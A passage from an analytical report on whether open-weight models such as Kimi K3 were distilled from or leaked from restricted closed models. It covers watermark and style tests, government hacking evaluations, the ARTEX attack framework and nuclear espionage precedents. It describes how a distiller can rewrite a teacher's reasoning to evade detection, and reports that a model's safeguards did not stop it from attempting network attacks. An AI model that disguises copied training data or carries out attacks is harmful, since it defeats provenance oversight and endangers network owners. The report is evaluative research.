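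K3 might also predict Claude's text well because it is large and capable, and such models predict most competent writing better. DeepSeek V4 Flash is not an ideal comparison because it is the lighter model of its family. Inkling, the second comparison model, isn't fully independent because Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early training data. If K2.5 had picked up habits from Claude, they do not seem to have carried over strongly to Inkling.

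A second experiment in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* is less open to the objection about size, because it compares each model with itself. The researchers began K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Claude's, often just a few words such as "This is a known", and let K3 write the rest. They measured how many short word sequences K3's visible answer shared with Claude's. The overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on science and mathematics questions, and from 0.20 to 0.29 on the others. It rose on 29 of the 30 questions.

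Inkling's answers hardly changed after the same opening words from Claude. When the researchers started K3's reasoning with Inkling's words, and Inkling's with K3's, neither model moved significantly towards the other. K3's reaction was therefore specific to Claude's words, at least among the few models compared. Those words seem to cue a style of writing K3 already has. In a related test, most of K3's shift towards Claude's reasoning phrases occurred within the first four words.

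Without such a cue, K3's reasoning does not look like Claude's. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two by short sequences of letters, and it reached an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. K3's 40 most characteristic words and phrases included none of Claude's 40 but 12 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly hedges such as "perhaps" and "likely". Greenblatt also thought K3's hidden reasoning was closer to that of OpenAI's models.

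The evidence suggests two possible teachers, but the White House named only one. thezvi was confident that any distillation in K3 was from Claude and not GPT, and these results make that harder to defend. The resemblance to GPT might also have arisen without copying, because rewarding short reasoning in training could produce similarly clipped prose.

The study states plainly that it can't establish distillation. Its samples were small, the passages may differ in places from what Claude and GPT originally wrote, and the open models ran on different companies' servers, which can change their probabilities. It also measured perplexity, the average uncertainty per token, on 120 programming problems:

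$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(t_i\mid \text{question},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally probable tokens. Most of the models predicted their own reasoning less well than reasoning by others. A model can therefore predict a text well without having written it or learned from its author.

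### Marks planted on purpose

The traces above are accidental, so nobody knows exactly how often they appear in unrelated models. A provider can avoid this problem by planting a statistical watermark. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random division of the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, with a new division at every position. The teacher model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text of *T* tokens. If *G* of them are green, the excess in standard deviations is:

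$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

A student trained on watermarked answers picks up a slight preference for the watermark's green tokens as it learns which tokens tend to follow which. Suppose 51% of the student's tokens are green instead of the 50% expected by chance. In 1,000 tokens, this is only 0.6 standard deviations above that expectation, but in 100,000 it is 6.3, which would almost never happen by chance. The tester must count each repeated phrase only once, because a stock phrase that happens to use green tokens would otherwise inflate the total.

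In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call radioactivity. They fine-tuned a model on a mix of ordinary and watermarked answers and detected the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A few billion copied tokens would make up much less than 5% of K3's full training data, though perhaps not of the data used in its final training stage.

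A positive watermark test would be much stronger evidence of the teacher's identity than a name or a turn of phrase, because an unrelated model would not be expected to favour tokens selected by a secret key. It would not show how the text reached the student, since customers publish watermarked answers and another developer may collect them from the web. The provider could rule this out by using a different key for each suspicious group of accounts. A match with one of those keys would then connect the student to that group.

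US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave no evidence for his claim about watermarks. Checking such a claim requires at least the number of tokens tested, the p-value, and the result of the same test on unrelated models. A neutral laboratory would also need the watermark key and proof that it existed before the suspect model appeared.

### Inheriting a style and replacing it

K3 has also been used openly as a teacher, with its developer's permission, which gives researchers a rare chance to see what a student model picks up. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) had K3 write out its reasoning for 40,000 chemical reactions and trained a small Qwen model on the results. They then counted how often each model reconsidered its reasoning with phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider".

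The original Qwen model expressed second thoughts every time. Only 11% of K3's training examples contained them, and after training on those examples the student expressed them in 13% of cases, so it had picked up its teacher's style in this respect. But K3 does not write this way in every situation. Aneesh and colleagues had asked it for concise explanations in a fixed format and had shown it the right product in advance, and they suspect that either could explain the lack of second thoughts. An investigator who compared the student with K3's ordinary chats might therefore miss the connection.

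A developer can also deliberately remove the teacher's style. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) started from 5,000 public examples of Fable 5 doing programming work, including its reasoning. It kept Fable's answers but replaced the reasoning with text from a generator trained to write like the Qwen family, to which the student also belonged. Wang calls the result "family-native". A separate AI judge rated the replacement reasoning slightly more authentic than real Qwen reasoning, with an average score of 0.68 versus 0.66.

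The disguise didn't make the data less useful. The student trained on family-native reasoning solved 68.3% of the problems on HumanEval+, a programming test, compared with 64.6% for the student trained on Fable's own reasoning. On MBPP+, another programming test, the figures were 59.5% and 52.4%. The improvement is uncertain, since Wang trained each student only once and one student's score fell from 66% to 34% during training before recovering. But the result is evidence that a student doesn't need its teacher's reasoning style.

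In this version, the student still learned from Fable's answers, so a test for Fable's wording in answers might work. Wang also reports a variant in which a Qwen model rewrites the answers too. He says it performs about as well but gives no figures. If he is right, a careful distiller could train a student without using any text that Fable wrote, and the student could pass every test of style. A watermark would probably not survive such thorough rewriting either.

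Anyone could download the 5,000 examples of Fable's work that Wang started with. This also matters for the K3 dispute, since it means that finding a closed model's reasoning in a developer's training data doesn't prove the developer obtained it through fraudulent accounts.

### From exposure to capability

All these tests check whether a teacher's text was somewhere in the student's training data. They don't measure how much the student improved. K3 uses Claude's name and identifiers, so it was very likely trained on some text by or about Claude. The predictability of Claude's words is better evidence of which teacher's own writing a student was trained on, but this test needs good comparison models, and only a watermark could give conclusive evidence.

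Aneesh and colleagues show that a student's exposure to a teacher's examples is only loosely connected to how much it benefits. Their small student, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 1.2% to 31.0% on the chemistry test after training on 40,000 of K3's examples, but remained well below K3's 57.4%. A stronger Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, trained on the same examples, did better than K3. Even a perfect test of exposure would have given the same result for both students.

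The small student then trained on its own correct answers, without further help from K3, and its accuracy rose by 11.8 points, or more than a third, to 42.8%. It reconsidered in 15% of cases, up from 13%, so the trace of its teacher barely changed. The gain still depended on K3, because without K3's examples the student would have had almost no correct answers to train on.

The closest thing to an estimate for K3 is a guess by Gavin Leech, quoted by thezvi. Leech attributed 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains to distillation from Claude, and much larger shares to training for the tests and to shallow or dishonest ways of passing them. He did not show how he arrived at the numbers, so they are useful mainly for how he divided them. He attributed only 3 of the 15 percentage points to imitating Claude's text, and the other 12 to using leading models as judges, either to grade examples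 Moonshot made itself or to choose the best of several answers.

A grade contains almost none of the teacher's prose, so if Leech's division is roughly right, tests of names, style and watermarks would barely detect most of the help Moonshot got from Claude. The tests could just as easily overstate a teacher's help, because a developer that carelessly collected millions of public Claude conversations might produce a model that constantly calls itself Claude but is no more capable as a result.

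## Restricted cyber capabilities reappearing in open models

Testers can check containment more directly by giving public models the same kind of task that led developers to restrict their strongest models. If a public model succeeds, the capability is no longer limited to approved users, regardless of how the model's developer achieved it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published several such results for hacking.

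### A simulated company network

AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must reach a protected database. This takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI reports the average number of steps completed and how many attempts reached the end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a coarser score that groups the steps into nine milestones.

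AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) confirms the widely reported result of one success in ten.

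| Model | Result published (2026) | Attempts that finished | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models | July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

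The two results for Mythos Preview caused some confusion. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the early version was internal and about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while members of Project Glasswing received the much stronger later version. The restricted model's result is therefore the later version's six in ten, not the early version's three in ten.

Moonshot announced K3 exactly 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. By then, four publicly available closed models had also finished The Last Ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had reached this level by May, so a third developer reaching it in July is weak evidence of a leak.

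The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A member of the public would therefore get less help from the American models than the table suggests, while K3 would help as much as it did in the test.

### One success in ten

The difference between one success in ten and three in ten could easily be chance. Suppose K3 and the early Mythos Preview were equally good. Between them they finished 4 of 20 attempts. If those four successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the probability that K3 would get at most one of them is:

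$$\frac{\binom{10}{0}\binom{10}{4}+\binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{20}{4}}=\frac{210+1200}{4845}\approx 0.29$$

Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this probability to 58%. Reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 10% from one of 30% would take about 60 attempts per model. The probability calculated the same way is 6% for the newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, so K3 was probably worse than the model Anthropic was restricting.

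The average number of steps uses more of the data because it includes how far failed attempts got. K3's average of 17 is close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. K3's nine failures averaged about 15 steps, compared with about 18 for the early Mythos Preview's seven. Much of the five-step gap in their overall averages therefore comes from Mythos Preview's two extra completions.

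An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying again. If K3's true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that AISI built into it. AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

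### Four to seven months behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill. A technically minded novice could do the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest need an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI matched V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark's match in *Import AI 465* is looser, somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was eight months older than V4-Pro.

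Open models did worse when they had to combine these skills. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

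In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the best open models can handle.

That calculation leaves out the most important recent change, the jump of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose well above the trend. The closed models that AISI matched with GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro all came out before those two. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jump. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

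Open models are already much cheaper. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is the weakest of the four, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Weak at writing exploits

Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which The Last Ones tests only partly. ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, is a closer test. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit for each.

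K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models reached the final stage, where the exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 and GLM-5.2 never reached it.

The gap at the final stage is far too large to be chance. If K3 had the American models' success rate of about one in two, and the tasks were independent, the probability of 41 failures would be about one in a trillion. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. If the scores were the share of tasks passed, each would have a standard error of about 7 points, almost as large as the 8-point difference between the two models. Partial credit probably makes the real error somewhat smaller.

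The benchmark's narrowness is a bigger problem than its size. All 41 flaws are in V8, and adding more from V8 would not show how K3 handles other software. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run, so CAISI estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. CAISI gave this estimate a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models, which used more tasks and covered more skills.

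### Did the teacher refuse to answer?

K3 was close to the best American models at office work but far behind them at writing exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced offensive security work, so a developer who collected millions of Claude's answers would get many about programming and few about exploits. A model trained on those answers would then be weaker at writing exploits than at programming.

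This is a reasonable prediction, but it is not specific to distillation, because a moderate difference in general ability can look like a missing skill. Exploits have several stages that must all succeed, and a somewhat weaker model falls furthest behind on such tasks. In an invented example with four stages, a model that passes each stage 84% of the time completes half of its exploits, while one that passes each stage 45% of the time completes only 4%, or fewer than two of 41.

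K3's results in mathematics support this simpler explanation, because it also trailed on FrontierMath even though no provider blocks advanced mathematics. The pattern also predates Fable 5. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Another explanation, from Clark, is that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular benchmarks in a way that made it worse at unfamiliar work. Moonshot may also have put less effort into exploits than into the coding and office tasks it advertised.

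GLM-5.2's failure to complete any exploits would count against The Decoder's explanation if the model's developer, Z.AI, had clearly not distilled American models. But the US agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling them too, so the result is inconclusive.

A closed American model of similar general ability would make a better comparison. A social-media post embedded in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives ExploitBench scores of 38.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The post doesn't identify the testers or their methods. If the figures are comparable with CAISI's, K3 was about six points behind Opus 4.8. Any gap that Claude's refusals might explain would then be small, and K3's profile would look normal for any model below the Mythos class.

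The uneven profile is therefore only weak evidence of distillation. If 80% of distilled models and 60% of other models had such a profile (invented figures), seeing it would raise the probability of distillation from 50% to 57%.

K3's weaker exploit skill is much better evidence against stolen weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and a thief who stole Fable 5's weights would get that model without the classifiers. The copy would be as good at exploits as Mythos 5. K3 is worse at them, so it is very unlikely to be a copy of a Mythos-class model unless Moonshot deliberately removed the skill. It is also less likely that Moonshot trained K3 on a stolen copy's answers, because without the classifiers it could have collected answers about exploits too.

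### Open models since the summer

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model was almost as good at coding and security work as the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.AI first gave it only to trusted partners, much as the American developers do with their restricted models. However, a developer can no longer limit access this way once it publishes the weights.

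Independent results have been more modest. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, also found GLM-5.3 to be the best open model. Its lag of six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's range, so GLM-5.3 does not look like a sudden jump.

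Two commercial tests in November were more favourable to open models. According to Mediafax, citing a WIRED report, the evaluation company Vals ran a comparison that included GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme. The OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the goals in two simulated company networks, while a DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

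In the other test, the Israeli security company A Security had models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, ahead of the other closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. A Security built the applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. But every model ran inside the company's own system of four cooperating agents, which may suit some models better than others. Closed models may also refuse some of the work, in which case a low score partly reflects their safeguards.

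The gap between open and closed models may depend on the task, which would help reconcile these results. Open models can match many closed ones at finding planted flaws, but they trail moderately in long attacks on undefended networks, and they were far behind at writing browser exploits when AISI and CAISI last compared them. A test on which several models score around 90% is too easy to show that the restricted models have lost their advantage.

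Closed models have also advanced. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted route through it. With their safeguards off, both Astra models got through the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Artificial Analysis had ranked just ahead of K3 in July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

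The Last Ones therefore no longer marks the limit of what restricted models can do. A better test now would be whether an open model can get through Zero Energy, on which AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, the first open model would succeed between January and April 2027. Success in that period would hardly be suspicious because it would fit the trend, but a much earlier success would at least be a reason to examine the developer's records.

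### What real attacks reveal

Real attacks could be another indicator, since somebody may use a restricted capability that has escaped. The best public evidence on which models attackers use is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November. ARTEX is a free program that uses a language model to carry out much of an intrusion automatically. Its developer said he wrote it for authorised security testing, but criminals and other attackers have used it since at least August. The victims included South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

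The FBI reports that the attackers' copies of ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Attackers chose these models because they were capable for their low cost and had no noticeable guardrails when a request looked like security testing. Anyone can download the Flash models, so their popularity suggests that attackers find them convenient and isn't evidence of a leak.

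The number of attacks is an even poorer guide. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) explains that ARTEX can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. A new program can therefore cause a wave of attacks without any change in the models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the risk comes from the whole system of model, software and tools, and that testing models alone understates it. It also notes that Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI in autumn 2025, months before Mythos Preview, so even a serious automated attack doesn't require a restricted model.

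Attackers can also use closed models through other people's accounts. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a campaign that Amazon observed with decoy computers. The attackers stole the keys that customers use to access AI models, then used them to pay for the computing that found more keys. Like the forum group that used Mythos Preview, they did not steal model weights.

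Attack reports also arrive late. The FBI issued its alert three months after the earliest known misuse of ARTEX, and a victim may take longer than that to notice an intrusion and identify the tools used. The model often remains unknown. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department but names no model, so these cases can't help distinguish a leaked model from a public one.

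The cases with a known model also overrepresent attackers who are easy to detect. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the public internet, and mostly careless operators leave their panels exposed. ARTEX also produces a lot of conspicuous traffic. A state with a stolen Mythos-class model would probably be quieter, so its attacks are the least likely to be counted.

A single unusual attack could be more informative than any count of attacks. Investigators could rebuild the attacked system in a laboratory and give public models the same task. If several succeed, the attack isn't evidence of a leak, for the same reason that the Amazon researchers' findings with Fable 5 weren't evidence of one. If only a restricted model succeeds, a leak becomes more likely, though the attacker could still have been a skilled human, an approved user abusing their access, or someone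 using a public model with better supporting software.

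## Two nuclear precedents: the Soviet bomb and China's small warhead

People who suspect an AI leak rarely see the rival's records. In two earlier disputes over nuclear weapons, investigators eventually obtained a spy's confession, secret documents and, in the Soviet case, much of the rival's archive. In both disputes, the questions were whether the rival had the capability, whether it had obtained secrets, and how much time the secrets had saved. Each question needed its own evidence, and the answers came years apart.

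### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the date the CIA thought most probable. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and that by July 1948 they thought mid-1953 most probable and mid-1950 the earliest possible date. Burr (2009) found that the CIA repeated the 1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test.

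By then the US Air Force had already picked up the radioactive debris, on filters aboard a weather plane that flew from Japan to Alaska on 3 September. The American detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes, so the 112th meant little by itself. The chemical evidence was much more convincing, because laboratories found fresh fission products, the atoms left over when uranium or plutonium splits. British flights and American rainwater samples supported the result. Meteorologists traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The sampling flights had become routine only that spring, so the Americans might have missed a test a year earlier.

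The debris also showed that the bomb used plutonium, but not where its makers had learned to build it. At a hearing in October, Senator Edwin Johnson doubted that the Soviets could have found the best method so quickly without help. The CIA's director replied that Soviet science was very good. Johnson inferred a leak from a sudden advance, as some people later did with Kimi K3. He was right, but the proof came from a separate investigation.

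### How investigators found Fuchs

In a project called Venona, American codebreakers had partly deciphered wartime telegrams between Soviet intelligence officers. One telegram from 1944 described a technical paper from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. In 1949 investigators worked out that the source was probably the paper's author, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. The United States kept Venona secret until 1995, so prosecutors couldn't use the telegrams in court, which Pruitt notes let many suspected spies escape. But Fuchs confessed to a British interrogator in January 1950 and went to prison.

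This evidence did not depend on anyone's opinion of Soviet science, and it would have exposed Fuchs even if the Soviet bomb had failed. But finding Fuchs did not expose every spy. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reported that Oscar Seborer, an engineer who passed on information about the bomb's design, had stayed hidden for 70 years.

CIA analysts were also slow to accept that the spying had mattered. According to Steury, they still thought in July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, that the Soviets had gained nothing from it.

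### How much time the spying saved

Burr estimates that the intelligence saved the Soviet project a year or two, citing the historian David Holloway, who interviewed several of the Soviet scientists. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway said that the Soviet physicists could have managed without the intelligence, though he thought it would have taken them longer. Any such estimate compares the real project with one that never happened, and has to leave out what the Soviets learned from Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb could work.

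If Holloway is right, the Soviets would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without any spying. The CIA's forecast of mid-1953 would still have been two to three years too late. Spying therefore explains between a quarter and a half of the surprise, and bad forecasting explains the rest.

The analysts' worst mistake was to believe, based on pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviets had too little uranium. From late 1946, an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was producing very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. The amount soon reached 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and this much could have yielded up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts saw that the shipments pointed to two large reactors, but decided that the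 Soviets could not have enough ore to run them. Anyone who measured Soviet progress against the analysts' forecast would have overestimated how much the spies had contributed.

A shortage of uranium also limited how much the spies could help. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one dropped on Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union could not build it without uranium. Holloway said that in August 1945 the country did not know where its uranium would come from. A Soviet team in Germany had found 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The low estimate of the time saved by all the spying is also about a year, although the two savings may overlap.

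Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the stolen information, so, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and the physicists did the work themselves. Many of them could have honestly told an investigator that they had reached their results independently, and their notebooks would have supported them. Genuine research records are therefore poor evidence that nothing leaked.

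### China's tests and the document of 1995

From 1992, American intelligence agencies watched a series of Chinese nuclear tests that seemed to involve smaller and lighter warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999) explains that officials did not think Chinese science was advanced enough to produce these alone, so they suspected theft. Their main concern was the W-88, the most advanced small American warhead, which submarines carry on Trident II missiles. One reason for doubt was China's limited testing experience. It conducted only 45 nuclear tests in all, compared with 1,054 by the United States, according to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

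There were also good reasons to expect China to develop such warheads independently. By the 1980s, China had realised that its missiles might not survive a first strike, according to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999). Mobile missiles would be harder to destroy, but they needed lighter warheads. China had also developed nuclear weapons quickly before. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb and years after Soviet help had ended. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years.

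In 1995 a stranger offered the CIA some Chinese documents. One, a secret paper from 1988, contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on five other American warheads, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress. This was far better evidence of a leak than the tests, because Chinese scientists working alone might well design a small warhead but would not arrive at the secret details of American ones.

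The stranger was working under the direction of Chinese intelligence, according to a later congressional inquiry. China may have wanted to advertise its progress or set off a disruptive spy hunt, or it may have blundered. Whatever the motive, and whoever handed the document over, the accurate American secrets in it must have come from somewhere in the American system. But the document did not identify the source or show that the Chinese had used the information in their tests.

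### What the Cox Report claimed

A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox ran that inquiry and published its report in May 1999. The committee said that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, including every one then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and now had design information "on a par with our own". It also claimed, as quoted in Physics World, that China's successful tests of small warheads before 1996 would have been "virtually impossible" without the stolen information. A document showing that China had the secrets can't establish what it could have done without them.

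The intelligence agencies had finished their own damage assessment a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its programme by helping it avoid less promising designs. But China had also learned from publications, foreign scientists, declassified American information and its own research, and the agencies said the relative contribution of each "cannot be determined". A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the agencies also couldn't determine how much China had obtained. An outside panel endorsed the assessment. According to Hecker, the reviewers thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American warheads.

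Later reviews mostly took the agencies' side. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected both extreme views, that China had learned almost nothing and that it had nearly duplicated the W-88. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, in a critique from Stanford University, wrote that there was no way to judge how much China had benefited from stolen information. A former Cox Committee staff member replied that the committee's important findings rested almost entirely on classified evidence. But the intelligence agencies also had classified evidence, and they still declined to say how much each source had contributed.

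Hecker thinks nobody can make that estimate even now from public information. He also cites a recent history of China's tests, which describes the 1990s tests as systematic preparation for a ban on testing. He is not a neutral witness, since he directed Los Alamos, the laboratory at the centre of the scandal, from 1986 to 1997, and press reports named him as one of three employees the Energy Department planned to discipline over it. But he agrees with the agencies on this point. The Soviet estimate exists largely because Russian participants talked and archives opened, and China has released much less.

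### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The FBI opened an investigation in September 1995 to find the source of the leak and soon concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist at Los Alamos who wrote computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. The President's advisory board later criticised the search as too narrow because it covered only one warhead, a four-year period and the laboratories' bomb designers.

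In November 1998 the FBI's local office pointed out that there were ten other potential suspects. If the source was one of these eleven people, and nothing else distinguished them, the chance that it was Lee was 9%, but the source might have been someone else.

Lee passed a lie-detector test in December 1998. The following March, FBI agents falsely told him he had failed it and threatened him with execution, according to an account relayed by the Congressional Research Service. Los Alamos fired him the next day, and his name became public. Agents had meanwhile found that he had copied weapons files onto an unsecured computer and portable tapes. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear information, but never with espionage. He was jailed without bail, at first in solitary confinement.

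The case against Lee collapsed at a hearing in August 2000. A leading weapons expert testified that 99% of the information Lee had copied was publicly available, and an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony against him. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to a single count of keeping defence information without authorisation. The judge sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, freed him and apologised for how the government had held him.

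By November 1999 the FBI reportedly had a better lead. The Chinese document contained errors in its description of the W-88, and agents traced them to one of the organisations that put the weapon together. The candidates included another laboratory, a defence contractor and the Navy. The method resembles Stemma, which identifies copied models by their unusual mistakes. The American government had had the document since 1995 but had spent those four years mainly investigating Lee. A federal prosecutor who reviewed the affair found that the FBI had spent "years investigating the wrong crime".

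Nobody has proved that China's information came from Los Alamos. The scandal ended cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, which Hecker says has never recovered.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear explosion scatters debris that other countries can collect, even if the country that tested the bomb says nothing. Training or running an AI model in private leaves no comparable evidence. Open-weight models, however, are easier to examine than warheads, because anyone can download and test one, whereas American scientists never had a Chinese warhead to take apart.

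Few people know how to design a warhead, so investigators have a short list of suspects. Holloway puts the Soviet project at over 600,000 people in 1951, but most of them worked in mining and construction. The list for an AI leak may be much longer, because a closed model may have millions of users, any of whom could save its answers, and researchers regularly move between competing companies.

Secrecy also makes nuclear evidence easier to interpret. Governments classify warhead designs, so an American detail in a Chinese document is a strong sign of a leak. But AI developers publish many of their methods, so two models can share an architecture because both teams read the same paper. Nuclear research was once published openly too. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in several countries were working on the same questions, and two Soviet scientists used a paper published in Britain to estimate how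 much uranium a bomb would need.

The estimate of a year or two does not apply to AI either. Soviet spies delivered a design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Stolen weights are a finished product, so stealing them could save all the time the thief would have needed to build an equally good model. Distillation is closer to the Soviet case, because the developer of the student model still has to do most of the work.

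## Who is watching, and what must be reported

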